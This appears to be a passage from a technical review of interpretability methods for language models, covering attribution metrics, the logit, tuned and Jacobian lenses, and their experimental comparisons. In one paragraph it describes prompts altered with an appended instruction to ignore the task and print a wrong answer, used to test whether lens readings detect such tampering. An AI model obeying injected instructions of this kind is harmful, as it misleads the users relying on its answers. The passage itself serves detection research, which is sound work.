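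$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0} \qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

$D_0$ is the distance between the original output and the output for a prompt of zeros. If $D_0$ is 0.8, keeping the high-scoring tokens moves the output by 0.2, and removing them moves it by 0.6, then both metrics are 0.75.

This only partly answers the objection, since each sample still has zeros in place of words. The metrics' main advantage is that they use the size of the scores, whereas deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores.

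Huang and Chan identified a new problem with using the size of the scores, which is that Soft-NS and Soft-NC both favour methods with higher average scores. In a 100-word prompt, a method whose scores average 0.4 keeps about 40 words under Soft-NS, and one whose scores average 0.1 keeps about 10. The 40-word prompt will usually produce an output closer to the original, whichever words it contains. Under Soft-NC, the method with the higher average removes more words and so changes the output more.

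On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132. Five gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and reached only 0.086 to 0.091. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62 words and reached 0.138.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 1.11 words on average. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep 1.7 words on average and rank the words in the same order. Two methods with the same π therefore keep the same average number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the measurement for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

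### One model, three tests, different winners

Huang and Chan used the corrected metrics to compare Grad-ELLM with random scores and seven existing methods. Grad-ELLM multiplies the vectors that attention passes on from each token by the gradient of the logit and discards negative results. The existing methods included DeepLIFT, which compares neuron activations with those for a reference input, and value zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time inside the model. Huang and Chan ran the comparison on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with yes-or-no questions about a passage, questions about stories, Wikipedia biographies and two sets of film reviews.

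The table gives average results for Llama on three of their tests. In the middle column, the model reuses the attention weights from the original prompt, so removing a token changes the content the heads pass on but not where they draw it from. The insertion column measures how often the answer differs from the original answer as words are added back, and covers only the three classification datasets.

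| Method | Corrected Soft-NS (higher is better) | The same with attention fixed (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.401 | 0.566 | 0.175 |
| Random scores | 0.379 | 0.482 | 0.213 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.339 | 0.584 | 0.142 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.339 | 0.575 | 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.331 | 0.571 | 0.153 |
| Input times gradient | 0.329 | 0.582 | 0.144 |
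| Last-layer attention | 0.278 | 0.569 | 0.152 |
| Value zeroing | 0.221 | 0.574 | 0.150 |

Random scores beat every established method in the first column but lose to all of them in the other two. Grad-ELLM falls from first place to second from last. The reversal in the middle column suggests that random scores did well partly because attention shifts when embeddings are removed, an artefact that soft perturbation should have avoided. Fixing the attention weights is artificial too, since in normal use the model never combines attention weights from the intact prompt with a damaged one.

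No method scores highest on sufficiency in every setting. Grad-ELLM has the highest corrected Soft-NS on both small models, but last-layer attention scores highest on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (0.619, against 0.593 for Grad-ELLM). With attention fixed, DeepLIFT scores highest on Llama and gradient saliency on Mistral.

The comprehensiveness results are even harder to interpret. On Mistral, random scores came first with a corrected Soft-NC of 0.548, ahead of Grad-ELLM with 0.491. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral's design makes it rely on many words at once, but random scores also came second on the smaller Llama. These results contradict their appendix, which states that random scores perform poorly under the corrected metrics. For the yes-or-no questions on Llama, the metric reached 2.46, which means removing some words changed the output more than twice as much as blanking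 out the whole prompt. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the model's response to damaged text still doesn't measure what it did with the intact text.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces another new method that comes first in the paper's own tests. The method, LTP, is designed to score prompt tokens and internal components with one forward and one backward pass. It starts from the column of W_U for the token to be explained and carries this vector backwards through the layers. At each layer, it computes the direction in the layer's input that would raise the token's logit. Most of these steps are simple matrix multiplications, because LTP holds attention weights and neuron activations fixed at their values for the prompt.

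Each prompt position has its own carried-back vector at the bottom of the network, and the score of the token there is the dot product of this vector with the token's embedding. For example, an embedding of (1, 2) and a vector of (0.5, 0.25) give a score of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

LTP divides the credit for an attention head's output equally between the content the head moves and its attention weights, much like the halving rule in layer-wise relevance propagation. The split makes a large difference on IMDb reviews, where Jantsch and colleagues report a total of 38.26 with equal shares, 27.44 when all the credit goes to content and 6.54 when none of it does.

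These totals come from two tests that replace token embeddings with zeros. Disruption is the area under the probability curve as the highest-scoring tokens disappear, and recovery is the area when only the highest-scoring tokens remain. The total is recovery minus disruption. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues measured the following totals for factual statements to complete (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb):

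| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input times gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP has a large lead on IMDb, where many words convey the sentiment, but a small one on SQuAD, where the answer is usually in one short span. Averaged attention weights do almost as well as LTP on SQuAD, although they don't account for the information the heads pass on. LTP has better recovery on SQuAD (92.51 against 89.46), but averaged attention has slightly better disruption (17.06 against 17.73).

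The IMDb total is 30.17 in this table but 38.26 in the analysis of credit shares, for what appears to be the same model, dataset and setting. Jantsch and colleagues report results from a single run, so this eight-point gap makes smaller differences between methods hard to trust. LTP also scores lower than another method in two of their additional tests. Averaged attention scores 31.85 on IMDb with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 26.32 for LTP, and a method called DePass scores 20.50 on Known 1000 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 15.83 for LTP.

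### Comparisons by the inventors

Researchers who propose an attribution method usually also choose the baselines, datasets and metrics used to test it, and their method usually scores best. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers in Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, picking the number that scored best on the same metrics they reported. Jantsch and colleagues borrowed their treatment of attention weights from AttnLRP but did not compare their method with AttnLRP on token attribution.

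A method can do much worse in someone else's comparison. HETA, the curvature-based method described earlier, beat nine others in its inventors' tests. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with seven methods on models that answer questions about images. On the MMStar benchmark, when the methods ranked only the parts of the image, HETA came last in both the insertion and deletion tests, while AttnLRP came second. This comparison isn't neutral either, because Yuan and colleagues designed the winning method, VTRACE. It also used images, while HETA was intended for text.

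### What a complete and linear method can't guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on integrated gradients and Shapley values that better experiments would not remove. Their theorem assumes that a method satisfies completeness, as those two do. It also assumes that the method is linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, the method scores each function separately. The class of possible models must include functions with different shapes near the input and far from it, which neural networks can represent.

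Under these assumptions, the scores can fail to show how the model behaves near the input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output or whether the output ignores that feature. The theorem implies that no rule for inferring such behaviour from the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing across all models in the class.

Two functions of one feature show why. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input x = 1. The function f(x) = x rises steadily from 0 to 1. The function g rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x, so it also goes from 0 to 1. Any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases, even though increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g. In a model with many features, linearity allows the same construction for each of them. Integrated gradients fails in a similar way for words, giving identical scores to the two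 toy functions from the previous section.

The theorem concerns the worst case. It does not show that any particular trained language model behaves like g, so scores may still be informative in practice. It also does not apply to methods that are not complete, such as gradient saliency and occlusion.

It also doesn't rule out methods that optimise directly for the user's question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. Someone who wants to know which words are necessary for an answer could search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes it. This search takes many forward passes and answers only that one question, but it tests the model's behaviour directly at every step instead of inferring it from a score.

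### Long answers

Attribution becomes harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose a prompt gives the price of an apple and the number bought, and the model writes "3 times 2 is 6, so the answer is 6". An attribution for the last "6" will probably give most of the credit to the first "6", which the model had already written. This is a reasonable account of the last step, but the user wanted to know which words of the prompt led to the answer.

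One remedy is to score the prompt against the entire response. The method of Shilpika and colleagues averages over possible replacements for a prompt token and multiplies the probabilities of all the response tokens. If the number of apples is unknown, the probability of "3" early in the response might fall sharply while the final "6" stays likely, because the reasoning before it is still in place. The number in the prompt still gets a high score, nearly all of it from the early "3". But a single score for the whole response does not show which prompt words supported the final answer.

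Yuan and colleagues instead trace the routes from the prompt to the answer. Their VTRACE method builds a matrix W whose entry $W_{ij}$ estimates how much token *i* contributes directly to a later token *j*. Multiplying W by itself gives the contributions that pass through one intermediate token, and higher powers give longer routes. VTRACE adds them all up:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

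γ controls the weight of longer routes, and the sum is finite because each token influences only later tokens. For example, suppose γ is 0.5. Prompt word A contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.8 to a reasoning word, which contributes 0.9 to the answer. Word B contributes 0.2 directly and nothing by other routes. B ranks higher on direct contributions, but A's total is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.23, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B.

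In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the evidence for an answer was an officer's cap in a photograph that the model had divided into 176 patches. The cap ranked 164th by direct contribution, 51st when they followed only the strongest route, and 2nd when they added up all routes. They also describe two other methods from 2026. FlashTrace follows contributions back through only a limited number of steps, while FlowTracer instead treats attention as a network through which a fixed amount of influence flows.

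These totals are only as accurate as the direct contributions used to calculate them. VTRACE calculates W from the attention blocks alone, discards negative contributions, and multiplies several of these estimates for every longer route. The tests also keep the original response in place while removing parts of the input, so they can't show whether the model would have reasoned to a different answer without those parts. Testing that would require letting the model generate a new response.

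Working with sentences instead of tokens makes long texts easier to handle. A prompt of 1,000 tokens might have only 50 sentences, and removing a whole sentence usually leaves readable text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) use sentences to explain commercial models that return only text. They collect prompts and responses from such a model and train a separate network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. The network gives each pair an energy, a number that is low when the prompt and response fit together.

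A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for any given sentence of the response. Its training favours selections where the selected sentences have low energy with the response sentence and the omitted ones have high energy, and a penalty keeps the selection small. After training, the network needs no further access to the commercial model.

That independence makes the method fast but weakens the evidence. The networks learn which sentences tend to go together in a model's prompts and responses, so they could select a sentence that fits the response well even if the model didn't use it. Rezaee and colleagues call their approach observational rather than causal. If the model is still available, a user can check a selection by removing the chosen sentences from the prompt and generating the response again.

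## What does the logit lens read at an intermediate layer, and when does it misread?

Input attribution relates the words of a prompt to the output without examining the states in between. The logit lens maps those states to vocabulary tokens.

To use it, a researcher runs the prompt once and saves the residual stream after every layer and at every position. Each saved vector then goes through the last two steps of the model, which are the final normalisation and the multiplication by W_U. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer ℓ, then

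$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The usual display is a grid with one column per position and one row per layer, where each cell shows the token with the highest logit. For the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small gives 14 × 12 = 168 cells, all from one forward pass. The last layer's row shows the model's actual next-token predictions, which it makes at every position in the prompt.

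### The first plots

The logit lens dates from 2020, when its inventor published grids of its readings for the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The input text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the lowest layers, some cells held nonsense and others held words of the right grammatical kind. By the middle of the model, the final prediction usually ranked near the top, and the later layers mostly reordered the leading candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top token was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" at some intermediate layers, but the final prediction was a comma, while the real text continued with "billion".

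The cells almost never showed the input token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and for W_U, so applying the lens to a bare embedding returns roughly the token it represents, but a single layer pushed that token out of the top ranks.

Another prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low at that position until the last few layers. The information was already available at an earlier position, but the readings at the second "say" did not show this.

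The mathematics doesn't guarantee such orderly grids. One could build a network with the same outputs as GPT-2 in which every layer uses its own rotated coordinates. Only the last layer's coordinates would match W_U, and the rows for earlier layers would be nonsense. Ordinary training discourages this in two ways. Each layer adds to the stream, so anything it doesn't change stays in the same coordinates. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

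*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports some support for this account from experiments that deleted single layers from Pythia 6.9B, an open research model. Only deleting the first layer made the model's predictions much worse, which suggests that neighbouring layers use much the same coordinates. But small differences between neighbours can add up over dozens of layers.

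### Paris, Rome and a change of coordinates

A toy model without normalisation shows how the logit lens can mislead. The residual stream has two dimensions, and the columns of W_U are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". At a middle layer, the vector is (0.2, 1.0). The logit lens gives logits of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6, which softmax turns into 21 per cent for "Paris", 47 per cent for "Rome" and 32 per cent for "the". The one remaining layer adds (0.8, −0.8), so the final vector is (1.0, 0.2) and the model predicts "Paris" at 47 per cent.

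Suppose that the remaining layer swaps the two coordinates on every prompt, turning (a, b) into (b, a) by adding (b − a, a − b), which here is (0.8, −0.8). Before that layer, the second coordinate stands for Paris and the first for Rome. The middle state already favoured Paris, but the lens misread it because W_U fits only the coordinates of the final layer's output. For a middle state of (1.0, 0.2), the lens would give "Paris" and the model would answer "Rome".

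The same numbers have other possible explanations. The layer might add (0.8, −0.8) on every prompt regardless of the state, in which case the lens's score for Paris is always too low by the same amount. Or it might add that vector only on this prompt, because an attention head has just brought in information from an earlier position. The middle state would then have favoured Rome, and the lens would have read it correctly before the answer changed. A researcher with one prompt and one grid can't tell which explanation is correct.

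### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for shifted coordinates and for constant additions. Their starting point is an exact expression for the model's output:

$$\text{output} = \text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} u_k\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $u_k$ is the vector that layer *k* adds. The logit lens replaces the whole sum with zero, which is a poor substitute if the later layers add something substantial on average. The tuned lens instead applies a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, both fitted separately for each layer:

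$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

The constant vector stands in for the average addition, and the matrix converts one layer's coordinates into those of the last. In the toy model with swapped coordinates, the correct matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with b = (0, 0). It turns (0.2, 1.0) into (1.0, 0.2), so the reading becomes "Paris" at 47 per cent. If the layer adds the same vector on every prompt, b = (0.8, −0.8) gives the right answer with no matrix at all. If a head brings in new information that the middle state gives no hint of, no choice of A and b can help, because the lens has only the one vector to work with.

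Fitting begins with a matrix that changes nothing, so the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens. Training then adjusts A and b to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution *p* and the lens's distribution *q*, averaged over a large body of text:

$$D_{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. In the toy model, the divergence is 0.30 bits for the logit lens and zero for the corrected lens. The model's weights stay fixed.

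Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's final distribution, rather than the actual next word in the text, so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model had. For GPT-2 small, each layer's correction has about 590,000 numbers, whereas a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have 38.6 million. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and Belrose and colleagues fitted a full set of corrections in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

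A lens fitted to one model also works reasonably well on models fine-tuned from it. Belrose and colleagues fitted a lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On ordinary text, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens fitted to Vicuna itself. On conversations, they found no significant difference.

### Where the plain lens fails

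Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens gives poor readings for the open models GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers, the opposite of what the first GPT-2 grids showed. This difference could come entirely from how well W_U fits each model's middle layers, so the grids alone don't establish that BLOOM retains its input for longer than GPT-2 does. An older workaround for GPT-Neo passes the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before applying W_U. Even with this workaround, the readings for one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible tokens much earlier.

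The plain lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A difference of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a token is typically a sixteenth of the model's, weighting tokens by how often the model predicts them. The averages would roughly agree if the lens only gave vaguer versions of the model's predictions. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

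Because of this bias, a rise in a token's probability between two layers is not reliable evidence that the layers in between added support for that token, though the grids are commonly interpreted that way. Suppose the probability of "Paris" rises from 1 per cent at layer 10 to 30 per cent at layer 20. If the lens underrates "Paris" at layer 10 on all texts, part of that rise would appear on any prompt. The tuned lens has much less of this bias.

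Belrose and colleagues also measured the drift between layers directly. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they calculated a covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate of the residual stream varies and which coordinates vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, and the matrix often changed sharply at the last layer. Two coordinates that appear early in the network and have extremely large variance caused part of the change, but the gradual drift remained after the researchers removed them.

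If drift causes the plain lens to fail, a correction fitted to one layer should work on nearby layers and get worse with distance. Belrose and colleagues tested this by applying each layer's correction to every other layer. Accuracy fell only slightly between neighbouring layers, and it fell more between layers with less similar covariance matrices (the rank correlation between similarity and accuracy loss was −0.78).

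*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a decoding accuracy in the middle layers of about 0.05 to 0.08 with the logit lens and still only 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear lens. The model was small, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and unusual in design. Oskin had replaced its ordinary neurons and attention values largely with units whose inputs are limited to the range from 0 to 1, so that each would detect something definite. The direction of the gap between the two lenses matches the earlier evidence, but the figures come from a single training run of this model, so they are weak evidence for the size of the gap in a large commercial one.

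Oskin also gives an example in which the tuned lens appears to reveal the computation behind a prediction six layers earlier than the logit lens does. The model completes the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When applied to what each block adds to the stream, the logit lens shows related words only from layer 9 onwards, while the tuned lens shows "worst" at layer 3 and "opposite" at layer 5. However, Oskin took the logit-lens readings at the last position, but chose for each tuned-lens reading the position where the words were most relevant to the task. The choice of position may therefore explain some of the six-layer difference.

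### Early answers from a lens trained on answers

The tuned lens can hide intermediate steps because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. Given the prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Paris is the", a model might first arrive at France and then at the euro, and a researcher would like to see "France" at a middle layer. But if a state that represents France is usually followed by a final prediction of "euro" in such contexts, training pushes the fitted correction towards "euro" at that layer. The lens then performs part of the computation that the model does in later layers, and "France" disappears from the grid.

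Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in their survey of research on model internals, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the tuned lens skips more of the intermediate computation than the logit lens does. This is one reason for the Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's fitted correction with the average first-order effect of the layers between the one being read and the output.

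The tuned lens is the better choice for estimating the model's final prediction from an intermediate state. The logit lens may preserve an intermediate word that the tuned lens would replace, but only where the layer's coordinates happen to match those of W_U. If the tuned lens gives "euro" and the logit lens gives "France" at the same layer, "euro" is the better estimate of the final prediction, while "France" may be an intermediate word. Neither reading shows which token the later layers rely on.

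### Decodable, answered and used

A reading of "Rome" at layer 10 supports the claim that "Rome" is decodable there, meaning that a fixed procedure applied to the vector ranks that token first. The logit lens gives the output of a different network that stops after layer 10 and applies W_U directly. People often describe this output as what the model would predict if it had to answer at that layer, but the real model never runs in that form, and its training never rewarded layer 10 for producing a good answer by itself.

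An intermediate reading can be right when the model's answer is wrong. Belrose and colleagues extended an earlier study to BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens had been too unreliable. They gave the models a series of worked examples with incorrect answers, followed by a new question. With the tuned lens, accuracy on the new questions peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last, so the early readings were a poor forecast of the models' output.

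Readings can still help detect unusual prompts. Belrose and colleagues appended to prompts an instruction to ignore the task and print a wrong answer, and tried to recognise the altered prompts from how the tuned-lens probabilities changed across layers. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler method, which measures how far a middle-layer vector lies from those of normal prompts, did at least as well on all but one task. Because this method doesn't translate vectors into words, the tuned-lens detector's success is little evidence that the lens's words are meaningful.

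Whether the model uses the decoded information is a causal question, and Belrose and colleagues provide some evidence on it for the tuned lens as a whole. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's readings, then erased each one from the model's state by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't depend on by-products irrelevant to the model's output at that layer. But the result is averaged over many texts, so it doesn't show that a particular token decoded on a particular prompt played any part in the answer.

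Studies of how models handle several languages often start from logit lens readings. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-13B to convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The lens showed pieces of the word in Latin letters at layers 20 to 40, before the Devanagari characters appeared. They counted how often a romanised piece was the top token with a probability above 10 per cent, and found the pattern in other models and for five target scripts.

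Gurgurov and colleagues followed this up with causal tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, they took the outputs of five attention heads from a run on Hindi in Devanagari and inserted them into a run on Hindi in Latin letters. When they did this throughout generation, the output switched to Devanagari every time, so these heads influence which script the model writes in. The lens readings suggest that the model needs the romanised form as a step on the way to Devanagari, but this experiment doesn't test that. A direct test would remove the romanised form from the middle layers and check whether the conversion fails.

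The model's vocabulary also limits what a lens can show. Gurgurov and colleagues used the older Llama-2 for their illustration because its vocabulary has whole Devanagari characters. Llama-3 splits these characters into smaller pieces, which makes the readings fragmentary. An idea with no token of its own can appear only as related words, or not at all.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets users test a logit-lens reading as soon as they make it. In its example, one prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the other is an unfinished sentence about which city the Colosseum is in, which the model completes with "Rome". At layer 20 of the first prompt, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower". When a user copies the vector from that position into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt, the model answers "Paris".

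The swap shows that the vector contained enough information to change the answer, although the token the model then produced ranked only third. Because the user replaced the whole vector, the swap doesn't show that the part responsible for the "Paris" reading caused the change. A narrower test would change only the component along the direction that W_U associates with "Paris". If the answer stayed the same, the information that mattered would have to lie elsewhere in the vector.

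## Does the Jacobian lens correct the logit lens?

The logit lens applies W_U to a middle layer's vector as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies that vector by a matrix that describes what those layers do on average. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They use it to argue that models have a counterpart to the shared workspace that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. The J-lens corrects for the mismatch of coordinates between layers, which the logit lens ignores. It doesn't correct for constant additions, and the averaging creates a new problem.

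### From the middle layer to the last

A Jacobian extends the gradient from one output number to a whole vector of outputs. It is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which coordinate *i* of the final vector changes with coordinate *j* of the intermediate one. The J-lens uses an average of many such matrices:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_u}{\partial h_s} \qquad\qquad \text{JLens}(h) = \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\,W_U$$

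Here *h* is the vector at layer ℓ, *z* is the vector after the last layer, and the subscripts mark positions in the text. The average covers about a thousand prompts, every source position *s*, and every position *u* from *s* onwards. A vector at one position can affect later positions through attention, so the matrix covers both the next word and words the model might produce later.

In the toy model of Paris and Rome, the remaining layer turns (a, b) into (b, a). The first output coordinate changes one for one with b and doesn't depend on a, so the first row of the Jacobian is (0, 1). The second row is (1, 0):

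$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 1.0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens changes the reading from "Rome" at 47 per cent to "Paris" at 47 per cent, which matches the model's answer. It computes the matrix J from derivatives, whereas the tuned lens has to learn the same matrix by training. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens formula becomes the logit lens.

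The J-lens doesn't help if the remaining layer instead adds (0.8, −0.8) on every prompt. A constant has a derivative of zero, so J is the identity and the reading stays at "Rome". The tuned lens has a constant vector that would correct this. The uncorrected reading is a mistake if the lens is meant to predict the model's output, but not if it is meant to show what the middle state contains, because the constant carries no information about that state.

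### Why average over contexts?

Gurnee and colleagues want to separate the model's general tendency to output a word when a certain vector is present from how the model uses that vector on a particular prompt. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the two.

Suppose a middle state represents France, and a small push along that direction raises the logit of "France" by 2 in every context. The push also raises the logit of the answer by 3, whether that is "euro" in a question about currencies, "Paris" in one about capitals or "French" in one about languages. Averaged over these three made-up contexts, "France" rises by 2 and each answer by only 1. With more kinds of context, each answer's average shrinks further while that of "France" stays at 2. The averaged matrix would therefore translate the state as "France" even in the question about currencies, where the single-prompt Jacobian would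 give "euro".

Fitting the Jacobian lens takes a lot of computation. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each prompt needs one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts, that is 768,000 backward passes, although the software runs many of them at once and each pass covers all layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on only 10 texts of 128 tokens each beat the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests.

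Once the Jacobian lens is fitted, each reading takes one more matrix multiplication than a logit-lens reading. Users of open models may not need to fit the lens themselves, because collections such as *Jacobian Lens* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face supply the finished matrices. Someone who needs only the product of one prompt's Jacobian with a single vector can skip building the matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes a way to compute this product in a small, fixed number of passes.

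### Three lenses and a hidden step

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word, such as "Mars" when the next word is "red". The sets covered two-step questions, questions in several languages, passages that suggest an unnamed idea, arithmetic, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. For each prompt, they chose one position in advance and checked whether the concept appeared among the lens's top *k* tokens at any layer. They repeated this for a range of *k* values and combined the results into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

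The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and unnamed ideas, but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on unnamed ideas and couplets. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that forecasts the next token has little chance of showing the concept.

| Lens | Applied before normalisation and W_U | Concepts recovered | Match with the model's next-token probabilities |
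|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing (identity matrix) | Second | Mostly second |
| Tuned lens | Matrix and constant, trained on the model's output | Fewest | Best |
| J-lens | Average Jacobian | Most | Mostly worst |

In one example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model has to get from a planet to its colour. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below 58 per cent of the model's depth it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 per cent onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower, if it appears at all. This supports the earlier concern that a lens trained on answers would skip the steps before them.

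In the first third of the model, the tuned lens hardly uses the state. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant vector it adds there, its readings became nearly identical to those of the logit lens. Its better predictions in those layers therefore come from adding the same vector on every prompt.

The test has some weaknesses as a comparison. It doesn't penalise a lens for returning irrelevant concepts as long as the right one ranks high somewhere. With 25 layers and *k* = 10, a lens can return up to 250 different tokens, but the tuned lens has fewer chances to include the right concept because it often repeats the answer. The inventors of the J-lens also wrote the prompts.

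However, causal tests gave the same ranking. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model two-step questions and removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the residual stream. Removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The J-lens directions are therefore closer to what the model uses, at least on these questions.

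Most of the Jacobian lens's practical gain over the logit lens is between about 38 and 58 per cent of the model's depth. In later layers, the logit lens starts to show the same concepts, and in the last few layers all three lenses agree on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice.

### Results on smaller models

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer open model from Google, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "Spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. One prompt isn't enough to establish how often the J-lens shows relevant words at an earlier layer, but this result fits those from Anthropic's models.

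A post titled *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports less success. Gurnee and colleagues studied much larger commercial models and say they don't know how their findings depend on model size. The replication may therefore have failed because GPT-2 is too small, rather than because the method is faulty.

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, used J-lens directions on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They pushed the model's state along the direction for the concept it was about to express and recorded the smallest push that changed its answer. On all five question sets, correct answers took larger pushes to change on average than wrong ones. Using the size of the push to detect wrong answers scored between 56 and 75, where guessing scores 50. These results show that the directions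 affect the output, but they provide little evidence about the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens, because the experiments used only the last ten layers, where the two lenses tend to agree.

### Swapping one concept for another

Each token has its own lens vector, a direction at the layer being read. It is the token's column of W_U carried back through the average Jacobian, $v = J_\ell^{\top} w$. Moving the state along this vector raises the token's logit on average, apart from the effect of normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues use pairs of these vectors to exchange one concept for another:

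$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

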